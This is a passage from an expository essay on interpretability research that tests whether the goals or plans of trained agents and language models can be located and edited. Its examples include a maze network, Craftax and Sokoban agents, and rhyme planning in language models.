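Mini and colleagues didn't count how often the mouse arrived. They took the direct path from the start to the target and looked at the probability that the network gave to each correct step. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is their geometric mean:

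score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

Taking the *n*th root stops long paths from scoring lower just because they are long. For this test, the team removed the cheese from the mazes and targeted every open square in turn. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when editing channel 55 and 0.695 when editing all eleven channels.

These numbers are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If a mouse takes each correct step with probability 0.647, its chance of walking a 20-step path without deviating is 0.647²⁰, about 0.000165, or 1 in 6,000. At 0.695 the chance is about 1 in 1,450. The mouse would need a per-step probability of 0.966 to walk the path perfectly half the time.

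The score measures a mouse's general tendency to follow the path, so it can be high even if the mouse usually fails at a crucial step. A mouse with a score of 0.647 could still always reach the target. If it stood still whenever it didn't take the correct step, it would arrive after 31 moves on average. Another mouse could score 0.70 and almost never arrive, if it took each of 19 steps correctly with probability 0.99 but made the correct turn at the remaining step, a crucial fork, only once in a thousand times.

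The layout of the mazes also raises scores. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a follow-up on the same network, describes a regular pattern of walls and corridors that allows forks only on every second square, so a 20-step path has at most ten forks. An agent that never stopped or turned back, and picked at random between two ways at each of ten forks, would score (1/2)<sup>10/20</sup>, or 0.71. That is higher than either edit's average, and the agent would score higher still on paths with fewer forks.

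That agent has an unfair advantage because it remembers where it came from, while the maze network receives only the current picture. An agent without memory that chose evenly among all the open directions, including back, would score between about 0.41 and 0.5. The best comparison is with the same network before the edit. Mini and colleagues present its scores as heat maps and ratios and give no average to compare with 0.647. The heat maps show high scores along the route to the top-right corner and lower ones away from it. The ratios show that editing seven of the channels raised the average score at every distance from that route. Even a small increase can matter on a long path. If the edit multiplied the score by 1.2, the mouse would be 38 times as likely to walk a 20-step path perfectly.

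### Why some squares are harder to reach

With the seven-channel edit, the score was about 0.9 for targets on the route to the top-right corner. It fell below 0.3 for targets 25 steps off that route and to about 0.2 at 50 steps, the score of an agent that chooses evenly among its five actions. Averaging over all the squares hides this decline. The average also includes squares in the top-right patch, which are not novel goals, and squares that the unedited mouse would pass on its way there.

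A reader asked how often an edit could send the mouse to the other corners of the largest mazes. One of the researchers on the Mini et al. paper guessed about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but had not calculated the rates.

Some of the failures come from the network rather than the edit. Placing real cheese on the target square redirected the mouse better than any edit did, but even that didn't always work. In the 15-by-15 mazes of the follow-up study, the unedited mouse found cheese in the distant bottom-right corner only 40% of the time, so we can't expect an edit to send it there reliably.

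The distant targets may also be newer to the network than the others. Small mazes sit in the middle of the picture, surrounded by wall. In a 5-by-5 maze, the whole maze lies within the top-right patch, so the cheese could appear at the centre of the picture. Across mazes of all sizes, the rewarded positions spread along the diagonal from the centre to the top right. During training, the later layers therefore often received a high value in that part of channel 55 when the mouse was about to earn a reward, but would have received one near the top-left or bottom-right corner of the grid only by accident. Mini and colleagues' results can't separate the effect of this novelty from the mouse's tendency to follow its usual route, because the squares furthest from the diagonal also tend to be furthest from the route.

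### Does channel 55 represent a goal or a belief?

Mini and colleagues describe channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. In the comments on their first account of the work, a reader asked why the channel wasn't just the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief, and the channel does change when the cheese moves.

One member of the team replied that several channels, such as 42 and 88, record the cheese's location, but each seems to encourage the mouse to seek cheese under slightly different conditions. Another argued that changing the mouse's belief about the cheese's location counts as changing its motivation. On this view, the motivation to seek cheese is whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a place that normally contains cheese. Any motivation must be made of simpler operations that don't look like motivation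 by themselves, so it isn't surprising that one of them only records a location.

The reader accepted that motivations consist of simpler parts but thought the distinction between beliefs and values still mattered for controlling more capable systems. If an agent makes complicated plans, changing one of its beliefs may not predictably change what it does. A researcher who wanted it to put red balls in a blue basket would have trouble finding a false belief that reliably produced that behaviour, whereas changing its values might work. A member of the team agreed, and said the research aimed to understand how networks learn motivations, not to find a practical way of retargeting a very advanced AI.

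The team's experiments with the cheese vector favour the reader's description. Subtracting the vector in 100 mazes cut the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03, whereas random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent. If the vector represented how much the mouse wanted cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more often, but it had almost no effect. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, but a desire for cheese should apply wherever the cheese is.

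In several mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. This suggests that the vector mostly signals to later layers that there is cheese in a particular place, so subtracting it removes that information and adding it repeats what the network already has. The match wasn't exact in every maze, so the vector must do something else as well.

Setting an activation in channel 55 to +5.5 therefore probably makes the network represent cheese where there is none, but the mouse would still have to find a route there.

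### Did the mouse find a route?

The network can find its way through unfamiliar mazes to the top-right corner, which a fixed list of turns couldn't do. The edit has to show that the network can also find its way to other destinations. It might have a general ability to find routes, or it might combine a route to the corner with an attraction to cheese that only affects it when the cheese is nearby.

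*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* gives some idea of how those two influences combine. The follow-up compared two mazes that differed only in the position of one wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse had to go up in one maze and right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer distinguished them. Across eight mazes made by rotating the pair, its activations summed to more than 35 in the two where the way to the cheese was up, and to 10.4 or less in the other six.

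In mazes with cheese in the usual patch, the cheese was almost certainly up if the total was above 30. When the cheese was elsewhere and the total was high, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, but it usually didn't find the cheese. The pattern was the same for channel 73 and moves to the right. At decision squares where channel 73 was high and the cheese was outside the patch, going right led to the cheese 33% of the time and to the top-right corner 67% of the time.

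Setting channel 121 to zero confirmed that it affects behaviour. In 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the share in which the mouse found it rose from 40% to 52%. The change helped in 15.7% of the mazes and did harm in 3.5%. The suggested explanation is that many parts of the network each push for a particular move, some because of the cheese and others because of the corner, and the last layers add up the pushes. Editing channel 55 would then strengthen the push towards the target, and would succeed only when that push outweighed the one towards the corner.

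This explanation leaves open how the network determines which way to push. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) found features for walls and pathways in a network trained on random mazes, along with the same bias towards the top right. Those features don't show whether the network finds routes, because an agent that only avoids walking into walls would also need information about walls and pathways.

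One possible mechanism is a signal that spreads from the cheese along the corridors and weakens with each step. Convolutional layers could do this well because they pass information between neighbouring patches. The network would then find routes, but only short ones. The mouse would follow corridors correctly when the cheese was a short walk away and lose the signal when the walk was long, even if the cheese was close in a straight line. This mechanism fits the effect of the number of steps, but Mini and colleagues didn't test for it.

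One reader of the original study suggested looking for the layer at which subtracting a cheese vector stops working. The reader argued that the network is still interpreting the picture before that layer and must have begun to plan its moves after it. This could help locate the relevant computation, though a simple rule that doesn't compare routes could also produce a change from "cheese here" to "go up".

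### Mazes that would settle it

A better test would use pairs of mazes like the pair that revealed channel 121, but with an edited target and no cheese. Suppose the mouse comes to a fork where it can go up or right. The top-right corner is up, and the target is directly above the fork. In maze A, the path to the target starts by going up. In maze B, the researcher has moved one wall some distance from the fork, so the path starts by going right, away from the target, and then turns back. The path to the corner is the same in both mazes.

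| What determines the mouse's move | Maze A | Maze B |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of going to the top-right corner | up | up |
| Straight-line pull towards the target | up | up |
| A route to the target | up | right |

If the mouse goes up in both mazes without the edit, but with the edit goes up in maze A and right in maze B, neither its habit nor a straight-line pull can explain the difference. The researcher should repeat this with many pairs, including mirror images, in case the edit makes the mouse more likely to turn right. Moving the wall gradually further from the fork would show how far ahead the network can take account of walls. A signal that spreads only a few squares would fail once the detour became long enough.

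The score should be the probability of the correct move at that fork, not an average over the whole path. The corridors before and after the fork are easy to follow, so a mouse could get a high average without making the turn. Placing real cheese on the target square in both mazes would also help. If the mouse fails with real cheese, the network can't find that route, so editing its goal couldn't show that it can.

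### Choosing between several targets

The cheese was the only object in the maze that the mouse could collect. Researchers later tried a similar experiment with Heist, a game from the same collection, in which an agent collects up to three keys to open locks and reach a gem. It has to collect the blue key first, then the green, then the red. The researchers trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, until it almost always succeeded.

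The same channels in this network responded to every key and to the gem, but at different average levels. The researchers tested whether these levels affected the agent's choice by putting the agent in the middle of a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one target in each arm. Without an edit, it went for the blue key 93% of the time, although it could have gone straight to the gem.

They then added the same number to every activation in one layer. The agent chose the green key 94% of the time with +4.8 and the red key 52% of the time with −5.8. Edits to the last convolutional layer sent it to the gem in at most 3% of trials, but an edit to the first layer did so in 50%. The agent could still navigate the maze competently after most of these edits.

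The network marks places the agent still has to visit with strongly negative activations, which rise towards zero once the agent has collected what is there. In a different edit, the researchers set the activations for three arms of the cross to zero, and the agent went to the fourth arm every time. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, so this result is less likely to depend on an abnormal state than the results from adding large numbers.

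These edits changed where the agent went, but it had already collected all of the targets, the gem and every kind of key, many times in training. Only the order was unfamiliar. The routes were also easy, since one correct turn in the middle of the cross led straight to each target.

The edits may also have changed the agent's record of its progress without changing its goal. Activations normally rise as the agent collects keys, so adding 4.8 everywhere makes the network's state resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. An agent whose goal was still to collect everything in the usual order would make the same turn if its record showed the blue key as already collected.

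## What happened in agents that play Craftax and Sokoban?

An agent that pursues many different goals and plans how to reach them would be a better subject for a goal edit than the maze network. An agent that plays the survival game Craftax pursues many goals, but it showed no sign of planning when researchers tried to redirect it. An agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban does plan, but every level has the same goal.

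### Probing for goals in Craftax

Craftax is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and tries to stay alive, and earns a reward the first time it completes each achievement. Many achievements depend on others. For example, mining iron requires a stone pickaxe, mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, and making any pickaxe requires a crafting table, which is made from wood. A planner that needed iron could work backward through these steps and begin by going to the nearest tree.

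Thomas Bush, the first author of the Sokoban study, chose Craftax partly for these chains. *Searching for Goals* describes his small-scale test of Wentworth's idea of retargeting the search. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 5 million weights and a store of its past observations. It had trained for 1 billion steps on the game's ordinary rewards and had no built-in search procedure or model of the game.

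Bush first looked for a goal representation in the agent's activations. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, another version of the same write-up, lists four candidates: the next achievement the agent would complete, the next kind of item it would gather, the next item it would make, and the next square it would interact with. Bush trained one set of linear probes to predict each of these from the activations and another to predict them from the raw observation. Both sets were accurate, and the activation probes did no better than the observation probes. What the agent can see and is carrying often makes it clear what it should do next. Bush then added the probes' vectors to the activations as steering vectors, but the agent didn't take up other goals.

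### Grafting weights from a retrained copy

Changing the weights worked better. Bush trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps each, rewarding each copy for only one of twelve tasks, such as killing cows or making torches. A penalty during training kept each copy's weights close to the original's. Bush then transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough to make the original agent score as well as the copy on the copy's task.

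The transplanted weights seem to relate to particular tasks. When Bush repeated the extra training five times with the same reward but different random episodes, many of the same weights changed most each time. If each run's top 25,000 weights had been chosen at random, almost certainly no weight would have appeared in all five. Training the agent to hunt zombies also changed many of the same weights as training it to hunt skeletons, which takes similar skills. When Bush transplanted the weights for two tasks at once, the agent usually pursued both.

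None of this gives the agent a novel goal. It had already earned rewards for ten of the twelve tasks in its original training. The other two, placing stone on water and on lava, were at least useful for getting around the map. Even if those two count as new, the weights transplanted for each came from a copy of the agent that had spent 50 million steps earning rewards for that task. In the ring of eight rooms, this would be like training a copy of the agent to reach room 6, then pasting its goal-action pairs into the original. The original would go straight to room 6 without working anything out.

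Bush measured the total reward each agent earned, which also can't distinguish planning from habit. An agent can earn a high reward for killing cows by chasing any cow it sees. Mining iron is harder to explain as habit, because the agent must first make a stone pickaxe, a step the new reward doesn't cover. But the original training had already given the agent reason to learn the whole sequence.

In *Searching for Goals*, Bush concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, which a researcher can at least partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning that a researcher can direct at a new goal. Training on coal, for instance, may only strengthen habits that already led the agent to mine coal. Bush also found no shared set of weights that one could edit to give the agent any goal, because each set was specific to the task that had produced it. Bush calls the research preliminary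 and leaves open whether the transplanted weights might do something more like estimating how good each action is for a goal.

### Is there no goal representation, or did the probes miss it?

Bush concluded from the equal performance of the two sets of probes that the agent doesn't seem to represent explicit goals, but this goes further than the comparison allows. If the observation nearly determines what a sensible agent will do next, a probe on the observation will do well whether or not the network also represents a goal, and a probe on the activations will have little room to do better. The comparison is therefore a good way to catch false claims that a network represents goals, but it is much weaker evidence that the network doesn't.

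The failed steering is stronger evidence, but it has other possible explanations. By detecting nearby trees, a probe can predict that the agent will gather wood, and we then learn little about goals from adding the probe's vector. All four candidates also concern the next event of some kind, but a planner might track something more distant. A linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. And because this agent keeps its past observations, an edit at one moment may leave older information about the goal unchanged.

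An agent may also pursue goals without containing anything for a probe to find. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that an agent's goal need not be completely encoded inside it, because the environment partly defines the goal. For example, a mouse can be directed towards cheese without being aware of the whole goal. The paper adds that different systems can pursue cheese by very different means, and that even one system may use several algorithms, so a probe that learns from some examples may not generalise to others. A collection of reflexes fits this account well, since each reflex could reliably lead the agent to coal or cows when it encounters them, without any activation that represents the current goal.

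A researcher could make progress by collecting moments when the agent sees exactly the same things and has the same inventory but goes on to act differently. A probe on the current observation can't tell these moments apart. If a probe on the activations could, it would have found information kept from earlier steps, and the researcher could try swapping that information between two episodes.

It would also help to try the probes on an agent that is told its goal and so must represent it. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) trained such an agent on a long list of goals in Craftax-Classic, a version of the game. If Bush's method couldn't find and change the goal there, the method would probably be at fault. None of the listed goals would be novel, since the agent trained on all of them, and some would be unsuitable for the test. After 1 billion steps, the agent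 collected nine pieces of wood 98% of the time and made a stone pickaxe 91% of the time, but its success rate for an iron pickaxe was 0.00. If the agent can't make an iron pickaxe when told to, its failure to make one after a goal edit wouldn't be evidence of whether the edit worked.

### Reading a plan in Sokoban

The probes found much more in Sokoban. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible, and whether a push is wrong may depend on a box at the other end of the board. Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent agent with three layers. It runs through all three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next move.

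The team looked for a plan rather than a goal. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". Each used only the 32 activations at that square's position in the network. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. These probes did far better than probes on the raw observation, because working out where a box will go takes much more than looking at its square.

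The arrows also change in ways that suggest the network evaluates its routes. In one level, they first showed a box going down a corridor to the nearest target. Pushing it there would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. After a few more passes through the layers, the arrows showed a longer route for the first box. When the team made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of each level, the arrows became better predictions of what it later did.

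The agent needs more time when it has to look further ahead. In one set of levels, the obvious first push puts a box on a target at the entrance to a corridor, which seals off another box at the far end. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of these levels without any extra time. To solve at least half, it needed two extra steps when the corridor was ten squares long and three when it was fourteen. An agent that looked up a stored response shouldn't need more time for a longer corridor.

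### Editing the plan

To check that the agent acts on these arrows, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Left alone, it took the short one. At every step, the team added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short path. They also added an arrow leading onto the first square of the long path, until the agent had stepped there. In another 200 levels they did the same for a box that the agent could push to a target by a short or a long route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level the long way, and compared the probes' vectors with random ones of similar size:

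| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most columns. The agent had only two paths to choose from, so anything that put it off the short one had a fair chance of sending it down the long one. The results also varied widely. For the agent's path at layer 3, the standard deviation across five sets of random vectors was 38 percentage points, so some sets must have worked often and others hardly at all.

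These experiments change the agent's plan but not its goal. The same boxes end up on the same targets whichever route the agent takes. The researchers chose the route by marking the squares to avoid as "never" and marking the first step to take. A goal edit would instead change where the boxes should end up and leave the network to find the route. The results in the table do show that behaviour depends on the representation, which any goal edit would also have to show. Much of the effect came from closing off the short route. When the team left out the "never" marks, success rates fell, especially for the agent's own path.

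In a further experiment, the agent had to work out part of the solution itself. The team built 200 more levels with a corridor that the agent could seal by mistake, and it solved none of them without extra time. One edit added a single arrow, which marked the agent as stepping into the corridor later on, but did not specify what to do with the box by the entrance. At layer 2, this edit was highly successful at getting the agent to push the box out of the way and solve the level. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detected a conflict between the step it now predicted and the push it had been about to make. The researchers had written in a later event, and the network changed an earlier action to fit. A goal edit is meant to reveal this sort of computation, although here the event was a step towards the agent's usual goal.

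### How a route grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain much of how such a network produces its routes. They studied a network of the same design, trained for 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels, and found they could read its plan without probes. A high activation at a square in one of the "box right" channels, for example, means the network plans to push a box right from that square. Some channels hold roughly the next ten moves and others hold later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times. Erasing what the 59 plan-carrying channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

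A route starts as short stubs beside the boxes and the targets. Each time a layer runs, its weights extend the stubs by about one square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The weights for going straight on are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it has to. When a piece from a box meets one from a target, they form a complete route. If there are several possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress one another at each square until the strongest dominates.

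Obstacles prune routes by producing negative activations. The weights that extend a route also spread these negative values back along it, which erases the part leading to the obstacle. In one large level, a route growing backwards from a target went straight on at a fork, turned at one wall and ran into another. Negative activation spread back from the second wall and weakened the route at the fork. The route then grew along another branch and joined the piece growing from the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it. Across 512 levels, this kind of intervention stopped the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85% of cases for the channels that hold later moves, and in 49% for the channels that hold the next few.

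All this takes time, and the agent seems to have learned how to get more of it. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a talk on the same research, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say the agent often walks in circles at the start of a level before it moves a box.

The network compares routes, as a planner should, but not by length. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step, so shorter solutions earn more, yet the activations along a route don't reflect how long it is. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route is completed first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two unfinished routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares short of completion, but the shorter one when the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter had two. An edit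 that leaves part of an old plan in place could therefore make a network that does plan take a longer route, and a researcher who compared that route with the shortest one would wrongly give the network a lower score for planning.

Distance is also a problem, as it may have been for the maze network. In levels much larger than those it trained on, this network's routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain its internal state by 1.2 raised the size of the largest zigzag levels it could solve from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25. So an edited target could fail because it was too far away for the signal to reach, even though the planning process was working.

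### What would a goal edit look like in Sokoban?

Eight of the network's 96 channels respond mainly to targets, though some also respond to boxes or the agent. A researcher could raise the activation of these channels at an empty floor square and lower it at a real target. If the network then built a route backward from that square to a box, and the agent pushed the box there, the network would have found a route to a destination the researcher chose.

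This might not work, because the network doesn't rely on those channels alone to locate the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its first layers start routes directly from the picture, while the target channels help stop a route from running past its target. The real target would keep triggering new routes as long as it stayed in the picture. The researcher would have to change what the first layers pass on, at every pass, which is close to painting a new target on the board.

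A more serious difficulty is that the destination wouldn't be meaningfully new. With 900,000 training levels, the targets must have appeared almost everywhere on the board, so the agent has been rewarded for pushing boxes to almost every kind of place. A different kind of goal might be to line the boxes up against a wall, or to keep every target empty. But training never required the network to represent either of these, just as it never required the maze network to represent a teapot.

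Bush says in *Searching for Goals* that the Sokoban environment makes retargeting infeasible, but doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is that every level has the same goal, which is to put boxes on targets. The network doesn't have to keep track of which goal it is pursuing, because the goal is built into the weights that start routes at boxes and targets. Shah expected a similar kind of search, in which a goal that never changes becomes part of the procedure. A researcher could perhaps change which box goes to which target, but the agent already does this itself when it finds that it has planned to push two boxes onto the same target.

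### Extra boxes and moving walls

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent plans for its usual goal in situations unlike its training. They gave it levels with five or six boxes and as many targets, and its arrows still linked boxes to targets. They also removed the agent from the board, so that no move could have any effect. The network still planned routes for the boxes, though in some of these levels the plan disappeared after many steps.

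The experiments with walls most resemble closing a door in the ring. After a level had begun, the team added a wall across a route that the network had already planned. In all five examples they present, the arrows changed over the next few steps to lead the box another way. When the team instead removed a wall to open up a shorter route, the arrows changed in only three of five examples. The team suggests that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones.

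Bush and colleagues selected these examples and give no success rates. Even so, the examples make it unlikely that the agent's routes come from a stored map. They also show that the agent needs several steps to replan, so a test that scores only the first move after a change could fail a real planner.

### Agents that can switch goals

A researcher could combine the strengths of the two agents by training a single agent to switch between goals that differ as little as possible. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes the first stage of such a project. The agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid with a moving obstacle and three coloured keys, always including one blue and one purple. During training, the high reward alternated between the blue key and the purple key in phases of 15 rounds. By the end of each phase, the agent usually fetched the key with the high reward. Fifteen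 rounds are too few to learn this from scratch, so much of the network probably serves both goals and only part of it has to change.

The next stage would be to find that part and edit it so that the agent fetches a yellow key. This comes close to the full test, but a yellow key may have brought a small reward in training, because picking up a key of the wrong colour always earned 0.1. The grid is also so small that the route to any key is short and simple, so success would be stronger evidence that the edit changed the goal than that the agent plans.

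Researchers at Google have redirected networks in larger worlds. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured places in a set order while avoiding randomly placed walls. One world was a grid, and the other was a simulation of a four-legged robot. The training data did not include the goals, but in the grid world a probe could decode which place an expert was heading for from the network's activations.

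The team then trained a separate controller for each destination while keeping the network's own weights fixed. A controller is a table of numbers *U* that changes the activations *e* at one layer:

*e* → *e* + *Ue*

A controller, unlike a steering vector, adds an amount that depends on the current activations. By switching the controllers on one after another, the researchers got the networks to complete, with a high success rate, longer sequences of destinations in orders that had never occurred in training. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although the probes could still read the destination well up to the last layer. By the later layers, the network may already have turned the destination into particular movements.

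Each controller supplies only a destination, and the network has to find its own way there between the walls. But the researchers trained every controller on examples of agents going to its destination, and they also chose the order of the visits, so only the combinations were new. A stricter test would leave one colour out when training the controllers, then construct a controller for it from the others. For the goal to be completely new, the experts in the original data would also have to pass that colour without ever heading for it.

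Some agents have a separate place for the goal by design. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* studies one that learns without rewards from outside. It represents its goal *g* as a list of numbers ψ(*g*), and each action *a* in state *s* as another list φ(*s*, *a*). It prefers actions for which the product φ(*s*, *a*) · ψ(*g*) is high. Training makes this product an estimate of

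log *p*(*g* | *s*, *a*) − log *p*(*g*)

where *p*(*g* | *s*, *a*) is the discounted probability of being in state *g* later on, after taking that action, and *p*(*g*) is the overall probability of *g* in the agent's experience. To change the goal, a researcher could simply replace ψ(*g*) with the numbers for another place, without needing a probe to find it. The agent might then take a sensible route there at once. But its estimates, like the entries of a successor representation, come from how it moved during training, so the researcher would still have to close a door on the route to rule out a stored map.

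## Can a language model be made to write towards an inserted word?

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. When it writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it could write most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then look for a word that fits, or it could choose the last word early and write towards it. To find out which it does, researchers have inserted a different last word into a model's activations before it starts the line.

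### Rabbit, habit and green

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see what Haiku represented as it wrote, they trained a second network, called a transcoder, to re-express much of Haiku's computation using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and researchers work out what each one represents by reading the texts that activate it.

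Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there, "habit" became much more likely as the last word, in lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The team then took a feature for "green" from a different poem and raised its activation at the line break, while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit". "Green" became a likely last word even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The same edit at any other token had no effect on the ending.

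Lindsey and colleagues repeated the insertion in 25 randomly chosen poems, using "rabbit" and "green". The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. Some lines read naturally, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which followed an opening about moonlight. Others are awkward, such as the description of a bot called Claude "who tried to be helpful and green". One line that the team lists as a success for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

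The team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

Ending that particular couplet with "green" is at most a new combination of familiar things. The model must have seen many other lines that end in "green", so it didn't have to invent a way to write towards that word.

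### A new ending or a new route?

An edit could change only the last word, so that the model writes "His hunger was like a starving" as before and then finishes with "green". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, distinguish two parts of planning, and this example would show only the first. Forward planning means forming an early representation that causes a particular later word. Backward planning means choosing the words in between so that they lead naturally to that word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also require both before they say that a model plans.

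Only backward planning changes the words that lead up to the inserted word. A model could store "green" at the line break and produce it when the line is about to end, without working out what should come before it. To write "meadow" because "green" is coming, the model has to use a connection between the later word and the earlier one.

Claude 3.5 Haiku showed signs of writing towards a word. In the carrot couplet, the "rabbit" features at the line break helped produce the word "like" through features that are active before comparisons. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the couplet no longer contained the comparison or the word "rabbit".

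The lines from the 25 poems vary in how well they prepare for their endings. Almost any adjective could follow "helpful and", and almost any animal could follow "like a", but "the meadow's verdant" points quite specifically to "green". The 70% figure counts only endings, so "helpful and green" counts as much as "the meadow's verdant green".

The words leading up to an inserted word are harder to score than a route through a maze, because a sentence has no shortest path to compare them with. One option is to check whether those earlier words change. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning when a single feature represents a later word and suppressing that feature changes at least one word before it. But an edit could also change an earlier word just by disturbing the model. It would be better evidence if the new words made the inserted word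 more likely.

### The regeneration test

Maar and colleagues devised a way to measure whether the earlier words of a line lead towards its rhyme. They had a model write the second line of a couplet, deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the same model to continue what remained. For example, after a first line ending in "brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With the first line gone, nothing requires a rhyme with "brick". If the model still supplies "trick", or another word with the same rhyme, more often than chance, the earlier words were leading towards that rhyme. The team estimated chance from how often the same rhyme ended lines written for other rhymes.

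The test can also score an edit. The team chose ten rhymes, such as "-ight" and "-ing", and built a steering vector for each of 20 pairs of them:

*v* = 1.5 × (average activations for the new rhyme − average activations for the old rhyme)

Each average came from 85 first lines. The team added *v* at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and used whichever layer and position had the largest effect. They then had the model complete 20 other first lines, 50 times each.

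They did this with 23 open models, whose weights anyone can download, ranging in size from 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Most edited models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one. Only the models that were worst at rhyming did so much less often. In one couplet, the first line ended with "a bird's wing" and the unedited model continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", the model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

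In every model, unedited lines led to their original rhyme more often than expected by chance, and edited lines led to the new rhyme nearly as often. The edited lines are better evidence of planning, because an unedited line might lead to its rhyme through its subject alone. If the first line is about a dark forest, the second may be too, which makes "night" a likely ending whether or not the model planned it. In an edited couplet, the first line keeps its old subject, so the subject is less likely to explain the new rhyme.

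However, the edit may change only a short part of the line. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights, the team traced the edit's influence on the second line to two attention heads, which are parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens. They then ran the model without the edit, but replaced those two heads' outputs with the ones from the edited run. In four couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of the edit's effect on the next word at the point where the edited and unedited lines diverged. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually influenced the choice of words only near the end of the second. In the couplet about the brick house, the edit changed "every trick" to "sun and rain" and left the first half of the line the same.

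### Words that change without helping

Hanna and Ameisen reached a different conclusion about Qwen-3, a model family that Maar and colleagues also tested. They studied models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights and found features for rhyme sounds at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those for a new rhyme by 7. In the larger models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without this edit, the largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time.

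The edit also changed the words in between, by more than two attempts at the same line differ by chance. But these changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen kept the edit switched on and gave the model couplets that lacked only their last word, some with the original wording and some with the edited wording. The model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme with either wording. When they switched the edit off and kept the edited wording, the model returned to the original rhyme about 60% of the time.

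These models could also rhyme in a simpler way, with most of the processing for the rhyme happening near the end of the second line. Features that detect the approaching end of the line become active and cause the model to look back at the end of the first line for the sound it needs. Raising these features early in the second line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two words too soon. Suppressing them cut the larger models' success rate to below 20% on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

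Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place while the edit pushed the model towards the new rhyme. With such a strong push, the model can produce the rhyme with little help from the preceding words, so their test could miss a small amount of preparation. The regeneration test removes every other reason to produce the rhyme, so it can detect a weaker effect. However, it can also give a full score to a lead-in of only a word or two.

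The edits also differed. Hanna and Ameisen picked out rhyme features with a rule that they say finds only some of them, whereas Maar and colleagues' vector can shift every activation at a token. Both sets of results would make sense if the Qwen-3 models prepare for a rhyme slightly, and only shortly before they reach it.

### A changed plan or a changed rhyme word?

In most models, edits worked best at the last word of the first line. That word determines what the second line must rhyme with, so an edit there may be much like typing a different word.

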